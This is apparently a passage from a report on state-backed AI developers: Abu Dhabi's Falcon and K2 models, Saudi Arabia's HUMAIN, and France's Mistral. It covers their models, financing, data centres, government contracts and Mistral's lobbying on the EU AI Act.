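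Falcon-H1, released in 2025 in sizes from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, changed the design as well. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows as the text gets longer. A state-space model instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, which is faster but can lose detail. Falcon-H1 uses both. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) explains that every layer passes its input through the two mechanisms side by side and adds the results:

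output = state-space(input) + attention(input)

In 2023 the Falcon team had decided against state-space models because nobody had proved them at scale. It had also cited as its inspiration the "bitter lesson", the idea that methods which make the best use of more computing power eventually perform best. A laboratory that can't outspend the leading companies has more reason to look for efficiency, and the hybrid design provided some. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that, in tests, its 7.6-billion-parameter reasoning model of the same name produced text 20 to 100 per cent faster than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-8B when writing long answers for many users at once.

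Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* reports that the model scored 88.1 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. That is impressive for such a small model, although the questions had been public for almost two years. TII's choice of rivals is more revealing. According to Bernama's *TII LAUNCHES FALCON REASONING* (2026), TII compared the model with open ones from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia that had 14 to 47 billion parameters. In 2023 it had compared Falcon with GPT-4. An article on TII's website in January 2026 still likened chatting with the new Falcon to using GPT-4, which was then nearly three years old.

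### Arabic and Emirati

In January 2026 TII released three Arabic models based on Falcon-H1. In October it released Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the dialect that Emiratis speak at home. Al Bayan reports that TII trained it on Emirati material, on standard Arabic texts about the country's heritage, and on synthetic data built from dialect resources. The Alyah benchmark tests everyday speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on it and beat every open model in the comparison, but this result doesn't show whether ChatGPT would give Emiratis better answers.

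Al Bannai said that having these capabilities in the UAE gives the country the freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. This is the best argument for a government laboratory. There are only about a million Emirati citizens, so a commercial developer has little reason to spend much on their dialect, but a government may want the work done anyway.

TII is also trying out very small models with Falcon-H1-Tiny, a set of 15 models that are each meant for a narrow purpose. MENA Startup Digest's *TII Releases 15 Tiny Falcon Models To Power Specialized AI* describes the idea that many tiny specialized models could serve some uses better than one large general-purpose model.

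### The university's K2 models

Abu Dhabi has a second public developer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose Institute of Foundation Models makes the K2 series. (China's Kimi K2 models are unrelated.) In September 2025 the university and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model matched or beat much larger open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, especially in mathematics. Part of the gain came from extra computation while the system was answering, so the number of parameters understates how much computation it needed to run.

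The team built K2 Think by further training Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By then, G42 had spent almost two years removing Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington. Relying on a foreign model creates less dependence than relying on foreign chips, because Alibaba can't take back weights that others have downloaded. But Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so the university could not fully know what its model had learned from.

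K2 Horizon, released on 3 September 2026, addresses that problem. It consists of six models, the smallest for devices such as smartwatches and the largest with 375 billion parameters, about twice the size of Falcon-180B. According to *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the institute published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. Its founder, Eric Xing, said researchers could retrace the development and reproduce the results, though few will have the chips to try this with the largest model. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) ranks the series first in size among models released this way. Most Chinese open-weight models, by contrast, come with little information about how their developers made them.

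So the university now does what TII did in 2023, on a larger scale and more openly. Abu Dhabi is rich enough to pay for both, and having both gives it some protection if one fails.

### Users and staff

TII's openness has been useful to other researchers. It published part of RefinedWeb, its collection of filtered web text, along with the 2023 models. Hugging Face later used part of RefinedWeb's filtering method as the basis for FineWeb, a much larger public dataset. Academic researchers also study small Falcon models. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), for example, switches off parts of Falcon-H1-0.5B one by one to see what each contributes, which an outsider couldn't do with a closed model.

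There is much less evidence of paying customers. Businesses can get Falcon through Amazon's cloud, as Amazon (2025) announced, but availability does not show that they are buying it. Download counts would not show this either, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. In March 2024, Adaptive, a company that some of Falcon's builders had founded to help businesses customize open models, announced its first funding. French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week* profile of the company named Meta's Llama and Mistral's 7B as examples of such models but not Falcon, a small hint that business demand for Falcon may have been limited.

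TII has had trouble keeping people, including these founders. Five of them had met at LightOn, a French AI company, before working on Falcon in Abu Dhabi. Several moved to Hugging Face in the summer of 2023, around the time TII released Falcon-180B, and left to start Adaptive that autumn. Guilherme Penedo, another Falcon author, went to Hugging Face and became lead author on *The FineWeb Datasets*. Ebtesam Almazrouei, listed first on the Falcon paper, now works at Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, according to DIPMF's *Speakers of the 11th Edition*. In all, at least six of the paper's fourteen authors have left TII. Private labs lose researchers too, but unlike a government laboratory, they can offer shares that might become very valuable.

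Falcon survived the departures, which a start-up might not have. TII appointed Hacid, who had joined in 2022, to lead the research unit, and it kept releasing new models. The arrangement's weakness is that nobody outside the government can force a change of course. A company whose product had slipped from third in the world to the small-model category would have faced angry investors. TII could redefine success, and its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told Computer Weekly that Falcon showed advanced AI was "no longer confined to a small number of countries". A good ranking among small open models is enough to support that claim, even if few people use them. The economist Paul Seabright worries that governments are bad at ending projects that fail, and this applies especially where there are no sales figures to show failure.

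Falcon provides real but limited insurance against being cut off. An Emirati ministry that has downloaded a Falcon model can keep running it on ordinary computers whatever the US government does, and can adapt it to its own documents without sending them abroad. That would cover translation, transcription and routine office work. It would not replace a frontier model for cyber defence or advanced research, and training a large successor would still take thousands of the kind of chips that the US government controls.

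## Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN

HUMAIN is Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. It builds data centres, rents out computing power, invests in foreign AI companies and develops an Arabic model called ALLaM. The Saudi government gave all of this work to one company, while Abu Dhabi divides it among G42, MGX and the Technology Innovation Institute. So far HUMAIN has signed partners much faster than it has opened data centres, and its chief executive acknowledges that it has no frontier model.

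### A company assembled from state assets

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, just before President Trump visited the country. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) names Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as the company's chairman. He is also prime minister and chairman of PIF. The chief executive, Tareq Amin, had previously run the technology arm of Aramco, the state oil company.

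PIF moved some existing assets into HUMAIN. By October 2025 it had transferred its wholly owned Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, according to PIF (2025). ALLaM also came from the state, as the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, had begun developing it before HUMAIN existed.

The crown prince has a say in how fast HUMAIN builds. Amin told Martin (*The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, 2026) that he was matching construction to signed contracts but would accelerate if "His Royal Highness" asked him to.

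### Aramco's 49 per cent

On 1 November 2026 Aramco acquired 49 per cent of HUMAIN, and PIF kept 51 per cent. The two owners had announced the plan a year earlier, according to *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (Arab News, 2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to HUMAIN, not to PIF, according to the companies' statement, as reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

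It is less clear which assets came with the money. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* listed what Aramco owned when the plan was announced, including Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from Groq, an American designer of processors for running AI models. The owners had not disclosed which of these would move to HUMAIN.

The Saudi government, directly and through PIF, owns all but a few per cent of Aramco, so the deal mostly moved money from one part of the state to another. It helped PIF, which has less spare cash than it used to, but Aramco cannot pay out the money it puts into HUMAIN as dividends, most of which would have gone to the government. The price is also a poor guide to what HUMAIN is worth. On the cash alone, 49 per cent for $2.6 billion would value the company at about $5.3 billion, but Aramco also contributed assets of unknown value,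 and the same government controls both owners.

About a week later, HUMAIN agreed a further $667 million in financing with another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund, whose chairman is the economy minister. The money is for AI chips, substations and grid connections. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the deals as the first under a programme that could provide up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of data centres.

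### The planned share listing

HUMAIN plans to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. Amin puts the industry's average building cost at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which implies a total of $33 billion to $36 billion. That appears to cover buildings, power and cooling but not chips, which usually cost more. Aramco's cash, the infrastructure fund's full programme and a $3 billion commitment from the American investment firm Blackstone add up to $6.8 billion, about a fifth of the estimated building cost. Amin wants outsiders eventually to provide 70 per cent of HUMAIN's financing.

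One way to attract investors is to sell shares to the public. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he began hiring a team to prepare for the listing. Martin (2026) reports in *HUMAIN prepares to go public* that PIF has been pressing the companies it created to rely less on state funding, amid a cash squeeze and falling returns.

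A listing would give HUMAIN capital it would not have to repay and require it to publish audited accounts. Kurt Davis Jr, a debt adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, said in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) that this could also make its borrowing cheaper. He saw the timing as the problem, because in 2029 HUMAIN would be asking the public to invest before it had done most of its construction spending.

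If HUMAIN went public, outsiders could see from its accounts how much it earns from private customers and how much from other parts of the Saudi state. But a listing would not necessarily loosen the state's control. Aramco has been on the Riyadh stock exchange since 2019, and the state still owns nearly all of it. HUMAIN's new shareholders would also have to accept a chairman who can order the company to build faster than its contracts justify.

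HUMAIN may also have a diplomatic motive for bringing in outside investors. Saudi Arabia is not in the more trusted export group that the UAE joined in July 2026, so HUMAIN still needs US licences for advanced chips. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, a Washington advisory firm, told Hancock that HUMAIN is bringing in the investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

### Computing power for other companies

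HUMAIN's main business is selling computing power. It builds data centres to order for very large cloud companies, which buy the chips themselves. It also runs AI models on its own chips and charges customers to use the models. The contracts help to pay for construction, since banks will lend against a large technology company's promise to buy the output. Amin said that computing in HUMAIN's centres costs customers about 30 per cent less than elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*).

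The biggest agreements came in November 2025, when the crown prince visited Washington. HUMAIN agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for xAI, using Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's partnership with xAI had brought the opportunity to the kingdom (Fortune, 2025). Amazon announced a plan with HUMAIN to put up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, some from Nvidia and some Amazon's own Trainium chips (Amazon, 2025). Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, would "provide, deploy and manage" them with HUMAIN.

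In February 2026 HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI, which then merged with SpaceX. HUMAIN's holding was converted into SpaceX shares, according to a company announcement carried by Zawya. SpaceX has since gone public, and Amin called the investment "a home run". PIF has disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, though it is unclear how much of that came through HUMAIN.

The investment also made HUMAIN a part-owner of its customer. Amin intends to repeat this through a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or bring staff to the country. This fills data centres quickly but makes demand harder to judge, because if a start-up spends HUMAIN's investment on HUMAIN's computing power, part of the revenue is the Saudi state's own money.

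Other countries' AI champions are becoming customers too. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports that HUMAIN agreed in July 2026 to set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for the Canadian developer Cohere's next models. On 24 August the French developer Mistral announced a collaboration with HUMAIN worth "hundreds of millions of Euros". They plan to develop models together, starting with cybersecurity and voice, and to sell AI to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia. The announcement does not specify who will pay whom, and Mistral promised only to "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres.

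### Plans and delivery

In May 2025, HUMAIN planned to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, at a cost of $77 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*. It has since raised its 2030 target to 3 gigawatts. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

Delivery is well behind schedule. In August 2025, Amin expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). When HUMAIN launched its Nvidia-based cloud at the start of September 2026, Ismail (2026) put the platform's capacity at 1.1 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 370 to 550 chips at two to three kilowatts per chip.

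HUMAIN has more than 1.1 megawatts of equipment running in total. AMD (2026) announced in August that a cluster of its chips was serving customers from Saudi Arabia, but did not give the cluster's size. HUMAIN also runs a centre with Groq that had users in more than 130 countries by August 2025, according to Semafor. Still, nothing HUMAIN has announced as running comes close to the 200 megawatts planned for Riyadh and Dammam.

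Most of the large projects are due in 2027 or later. Some of the projects may overlap. The table's figures for Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, come from Sharikat Mubasher (2026), those for the Riyadh campus from MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026), and those for the Nvidia expansion from EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

| Project | Planned capacity | Planned date | Latest known progress |
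| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia-based cloud | About 35 megawatts | Mid-2027 | 1.1 megawatts running in September 2026 |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | Late 2026 and 2027 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 250 megawatts, then 1 gigawatt | From the second half of 2027; 2030 | A first AMD cluster is running |
| Oxagon | 100 megawatts | 2028 | Announced in 2026 |
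| Campus east of Riyadh | 6 gigawatts | November 2029 | None recorded by May 2026 |

The chip orders have also grown. Fortune (2025) reported a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips in May 2025, with hundreds of thousands to follow over five years. By November the plan was for up to 600,000 within three years, some for sites in the United States. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* set out allowances for HUMAIN and G42 that month. HUMAIN's was 35,000 chips, about one-seventeenth of the planned maximum. Amin says an agreement between the US and Saudi governments gives HUMAIN access to all the chips it needs, but the governments have not published the details.

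Amin also says that HUMAIN sells all its capacity before installing it. Middle East AI News reports that customers were using over 90 per cent of the Nvidia cluster, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of demand for a system thousands of times larger. The October expansion is better evidence, since 50 of its 84 megawatts are for one American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

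Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Commerce uses the Nvidia cloud for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. HUMAIN's products include a chatbot, business software called Humain One and a line of computers, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). These products appear to be less important to the company than its data centres.

### ALLaM and the frontier

PIF calls ALLaM one of the world's most powerful Arabic language models but gives no test results to support this. Amin was more modest, telling Martin that the model "did relatively well" and had taught his team how such systems work. HUMAIN trained it on about 4,000 chips, roughly the number used to train Falcon-180B, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. Amin doubts that anyone in the Middle East has yet built a state-of-the-art frontier model.

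According to Al Majalla's *HUMAIN*, the company launched HUMAIN Chat, which ALLaM powers, on 25 August 2025. HUMAIN used M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, for a later AI platform. That choice suggests ALLaM was not good enough for everything HUMAIN wanted to sell.

HUMAIN still aims to train leading models, but it now relies on partners to do so. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, is helping it improve ALLaM, and the agreement with Mistral includes plans for frontier models that are strong in Arabic. HUMAIN also wants to offer customers systems from several countries, as what Amin calls a "Switzerland for open models". It has a commercial reason to put its own training second, because computing power it has sold to xAI or Cohere is not available for ALLaM.

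Amin presents open-weight models as his answer to the American withdrawal of models in June 2026. Like Abu Dhabi with Qwen, HUMAIN can keep using the models it has already downloaded, but it depends on foreign companies to release the weights of better ones, and American and Chinese developers could both stop doing so.

### What state ownership settles

State ownership has met almost all of HUMAIN's land and energy needs. The energy ministry has promised it 16 gigawatts of power, more than five times the 3 gigawatts it is targeting for 2030, and the planned Riyadh campus covers 24 square kilometres. Ownership also brings customers, including ministries and Aramco, which plans to use HUMAIN's services across its industrial operations. It has helped with capital too, but less than one might expect from a fund with $900 billion. Most of the money for the 2030 target will have to come from lenders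 and investors who want to see contracts first.

HUMAIN's access to chips still depends on the US government. Under its agreement with Washington, HUMAIN will not let Chinese companies train frontier models on its machines, though Amin says it may offer customers Chinese open models. The Saudi state also cannot simply provide researchers with deep expertise, whom Amin names, along with computing power, as one of the two main constraints on building a frontier model. HUMAIN's partnership with Reflection AI is partly meant to train its own staff.

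Foreign trust may be the hardest to obtain. The crown prince's chairmanship helps HUMAIN at home but could put off foreign customers with sensitive data. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, in a case about access to the data of the government's critics. A company that installs and runs its own chips in a HUMAIN building can limit what HUMAIN sees, but a foreign ministry or hospital that uses HUMAIN's cloud has to rely much more on HUMAIN's promises. A 30 per cent discount may not be enough to persuade such customers.

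## France: Mistral

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, releases many of them with open weights, and sells AI software and computing power to businesses and governments. Private investors own most of it, so the French state has much less formal power over Mistral than the Saudi state has over HUMAIN. The French state supports the company as a small shareholder, a customer and a promoter. In 2023 it also argued for the kind of light European AI rules that Mistral wanted.

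Arthur Mensch, previously at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. In May 2026 Mensch told an inquiry of the lower house of the French parliament, under oath, that the founders had expected a few large companies to dominate AI and wanted to counter them. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), puts the company's staff at 1,000 and its research budget for the year at €1 billion. Mensch was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year.

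### Who owns Mistral

The state invests in Mistral through Bpifrance, a public investment bank. It owns about half of the bank directly and about half through the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. Bpifrance joined Mistral's first funding round, worth €105 million, in June 2023, and has invested again since. In March 2026 Bpifrance and the state-controlled Banque Postale were also among seven banks that lent Mistral $830 million for a data centre south of Paris.

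In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion by selling new shares. The sale valued the company at more than €21 billion, including the new money, and was the largest funding round ever completed by a European technology company, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) reports that this was nearly double the previous valuation.

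Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, with PSG Equity, an American firm that already held shares, and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The European Commission set up the fund so that growing technology companies would not have to go to America for large investments. The fund combines EU money with larger sums from private investors, and the Swedish firm EQT manages it. The state of Luxembourg bought shares directly. Bpifrance took part again, as did Nvidia and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. ASML had led the previous round in September 2025, paying €1.3 billion for about 11 per cent of Mistral.

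These figures are not enough to work out how much of Mistral public bodies own, because Bpifrance, Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund have not published their holdings. The September investors together bought at most 14 per cent of the company (€3 billion out of €21 billion), and each €100 million of public money would have bought slightly under half a per cent. Bpifrance's older shares are harder to estimate, because it bought the first ones when Mistral was worth a few hundred million euros and every later round has diluted them. A total public stake of a few per cent seems plausible, but that is a guess.

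The government can stop a foreign takeover without owning shares. An investor from outside the EU must get the economy minister's permission to take control of a French company in a sensitive sector, or to hold more than 25 per cent of the votes in an unlisted one. AI is on the list of critical technologies, and Mistral also supplies the army. In 2020 the government used these rules to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment. Samsung could not have reached 25 per cent in the September round even if it had bought every share on offer.

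So the state could very probably block a sale of Mistral to an American company or attach conditions to it. But this power gives ministers no say in what Mistral builds. It also would not stop the researchers from leaving, which was the more serious loss for Falcon's makers in Abu Dhabi.

### The army and the civil service

According to the Ministère des Armées, its AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with Mistral in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed, which Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* dates to 16 December 2025. The ministry announced it on 8 January 2026. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much the armed forces will spend, and the ministry has not published a total.

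The agreement also covers public bodies attached to the ministry (The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), a Reuters report). One is the atomic energy commission, whose trouble buying American computers helped start Plan Calcul in the 1960s. The models run on French infrastructure, and the ministry can train them further on its own data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Mistral and the ministry also do joint research on robotics and on AI built into equipment (Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026)).

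When members of the inquiry asked Mensch about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, he replied that Mistral, unlike some other companies, claims no right to oversee how the army ultimately uses its products. He argued that the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks, and that Mistral's duty is to explain how its tools work and how reliable they are. The French state therefore gets from Mistral, as an ordinary customer, the freedom of use that the Pentagon failed to get from Anthropic, without having to own or threaten the company.

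In November 2025 the finance ministry and DINUM, the state's digital agency, agreed to test Mistral's commercial models in the civil service until June 2026, on a secure cloud run by the French company Outscale. The Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) capped the finance ministry's contribution to the trial at €129,849.19 and listed guiding purchases from mid-2026 as one of its aims. The trial had 10,000 licences, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026).

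On 16 June 2026 the government opened the assistant to about a million state employees (Boursorama, *Fonction publique*, 2026). It also barred civil servants from using ChatGPT and required a French model (Imperatrice, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, 2026). The timing, four days after the US order against Anthropic's models, made the policy look prescient, but the trial had begun six months earlier. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes an eventual goal of reaching all 5.7 million French public servants.

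Other public bodies have followed:

- The Caisse des Dépôts signed a framework agreement in May 2026 for 19 of its subsidiaries. Torregano (2026), in *CDC Partners with Mistral AI*, gives 40,000 licences at the start and up to 100,000 later. The institution is thus Mistral's customer and, through Bpifrance, indirectly its shareholder.
- NumSpot, a cloud company that the Caisse des Dépôts helped to found, widened its own partnership with Mistral in September 2026 to offer the models to other public bodies and regulated businesses (LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine : Numspot étend son partenariat avec Mistral AI* (2026)).

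The government also announced €655 million for AI in June 2026. The money comes from the state's France 2030 investment programme, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a question to ministers in the Assemblée nationale, and it pays for computing capacity, research, help for businesses and the civil service's chatbot. It is not a grant to Mistral, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* calls Mistral the most obvious beneficiary of the wider push but gives no figure for its share.

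All this is politically important to Mistral but financially rather small. Mensch told the inquiry that France provides about 30 per cent of revenue. That would be about €300 million if Mistral meets its €1 billion target, and it includes private customers such as BNP Paribas, TotalEnergies and Stellantis. DINUM's annual budget is about €55 million, according to another hearing at the Assemblée nationale, so spending all of it on Mistral would supply between 5 and 6 per cent of the company's target. The army's orders could be larger, but private businesses still make up most of Mistral's market, as they did for CII, the champion of Plan Calcul.

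Mensch wants to change this. He said public demand accounts for nearly half of Europe's economy, and governments should concentrate it on AI, where Europe has something valuable to sell, instead of spreading subsidies around. He believes American and Chinese companies already benefit from such purchasing. The ban on ChatGPT is a step in this direction. It guarantees Mistral some sales, but it also means officials will have to work with a weaker model whenever Mistral falls behind.

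### Presidential promotion and the campus at Fouju

President Macron has personally promoted Mistral. In February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, he told television viewers to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. That June he appeared on stage with Mensch and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to celebrate a plan to fill a French data centre with Nvidia's chips. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the role of national emblem as too big for such a young company, and notes that critics had pointed to a gap between the rhetoric and the reality.

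In May 2025 Mistral, Bpifrance, Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX announced a joint data-centre campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. They planned a first phase costing €8.5 billion, an opening in 2028 and an eventual capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Mensch told the inquiry that, as a rule of thumb, each gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years, chips included. At that rate the full campus would cost $70 billion, roughly three times what Mistral is worth. Mistral can be a tenant and a partner, but most of the money will have to come from others.

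A French campus that relies on Emirati money and American chips fits poorly with sovereignty if the word means needing nobody's permission, but Mensch uses it to mean leverage. He told the inquiry that Europe obviously cannot compete in AI without depending on outsiders. A continent has bargaining power if it makes and exports some digital services, but none if it imports them all. Mistral's sales material uses a narrower sense, in which a customer keeps control of its own data, models, computing and running systems. Even if Mistral offers both kinds of sovereignty, it could be unable to train its next model if it stopped receiving Nvidia's chips.

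### How good its best model is

Mistral released a preview of its current flagship, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token, which makes it cheaper to run. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said the chips were in a 10-megawatt cluster in France, a fraction of what competitors use (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

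Large 4 is the best model from any country other than the United States and China. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, concluded this about the preview, which ranked behind open models from four Chinese companies. The final version is only slightly better overall, scoring 26 on a combined index in *Mistral*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, against 25 for the preview and 5 for Mistral's Medium 3.5. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that this score placed it tenth of the 23 models in one comparison. The final version improved more on cost, which fell from $4.21 to $2.06 per test task.

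Large 4's best results are in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, three more weeks of training raised its score from 28 to 41 per cent. China's GLM-5.3 scored 40 and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but a chart in Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* shows it scoring 51 per cent on Artificial Analysis' cyber index, behind open models from Xiaomi (56) and DeepSeek (57).

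Mistral has trailed the leading developers for some time. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* ranks that earlier flagship 11th of 93 models at its release. But the argument for buying from a company in that position has changed. Stock told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for continuity, because they fear losing access to closed models. Large 4's users can avoid that risk by downloading the weights, as Falcon's can, although any company that offers Large 4 to others as a service must pay Mistral.

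### The AI Act negotiations of 2023

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties in areas such as hiring and credit and few elsewhere. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, which a developer trains once and other companies then build into thousands of products. ChatGPT made that gap obvious. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had to agree on a common text, and they disagreed most about these models.

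In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that would require every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks, check its training data, test the model and register it with the EU. Two weeks later more than 150 European executives and investors signed an open letter warning that such rules would drive AI companies out of Europe. By October the negotiators were moving towards a compromise in which all developers would have some duties and those with the most powerful models would have more.

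France, Germany and Italy then rejected any binding rules for the models. The Brussels news site Euractiv reported on 10 November that a technical meeting had broken down over this and that the Parliament's representatives had walked out. About a week later, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish descriptions of what their models could do and where they failed, with no penalties at first. The law would regulate applications but not the underlying technology.

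Mistral had made much the same argument. In a public post that month, Mensch wrote that the Act had started as a product-safety law and should stay one. He argued that if companies selling AI products had to prove them safe, they would demand trustworthy models, and developers would compete to supply them. But a small company building a product on somebody else's model often can't find out how the model was trained or what tests it passed. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology businesses, wanted duties on model developers for this reason.

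The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and it kept the tiers.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All general-purpose models | Risk assessment, data checks, testing, registration | Published model descriptions, under a code of conduct | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
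| The most powerful models | The same duties | The same code | Also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | No separate regime | Exempt from the documentation duties, unless among the most powerful |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In late 2023 only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded that threshold, and all of Mistral's were far below it. Macron still complained, three days after the deal, that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France held out longest among the member states, then joined a unanimous vote for the text on 2 February 2024.

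### Cédric O

Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs from 2019 until May 2022. A year later he became an adviser to the newly founded Mistral, with the title of co-founder, and bought shares in it. The magazine *Capital* reported in December 2023 that he had paid €176 for the shares and that they were by then worth about €23 million, a little over 1 per cent of the company.

O publicly campaigned against the Parliament's text. He signed the executives' letter of June 2023, and that autumn he warned that the Act could kill Mistral. The French authority that polices conflicts of interest had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government until May 2025, three years after he left office. But in September 2023 the government appointed both O and Mensch to its advisory committee on generative AI, so he did not need to lobby ministers privately to be heard.

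O denied a conflict of interest and said he had followed the authority's conditions. He may well have done so, which would mean the conditions were too narrow. They restricted private approaches to officials but left a former minister free to hold shares in a company, campaign on a law that affected it and advise the government on the same technology.

### Microsoft's investment

On 26 February 2024, between the member states' vote and the Parliament's, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would sell Mistral's newest model through its cloud and invest €15 million. The model had closed weights, unlike Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, the open models that had made the company well known in 2023.

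The deal infuriated members of the Parliament who had heard for months that strict rules would crush Europe's independent, open challenger. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had worked on the Act, said that the campaign for European champions now looked like a front for American technology companies and that Europe's regulators had been tricked. The Commission said it would examine the deal. Britain's competition authority also looked at it and decided in May that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral to justify an investigation.

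The sum supports that decision, since €15 million would buy less than 1 per cent of Mistral, which was worth about €2 billion. Mensch presented Microsoft as a way of reaching customers and insisted that Mistral would stay independent and keep releasing open models, which it has done. The complaint about candour is harder to dismiss, because two companies rarely agree on such a partnership in three weeks, and lawmakers might have listened to Mistral differently had they known about the talks. It is not public when the talks began or which French officials knew of them.

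### How much Mistral changed the law

The record shows that Mistral and a former minister with a financial interest in the company lobbied openly, that both took part in government discussions, and that the government ended up with a position close to theirs. The claim that France took this position because of Mistral is usually an inference from the timing.

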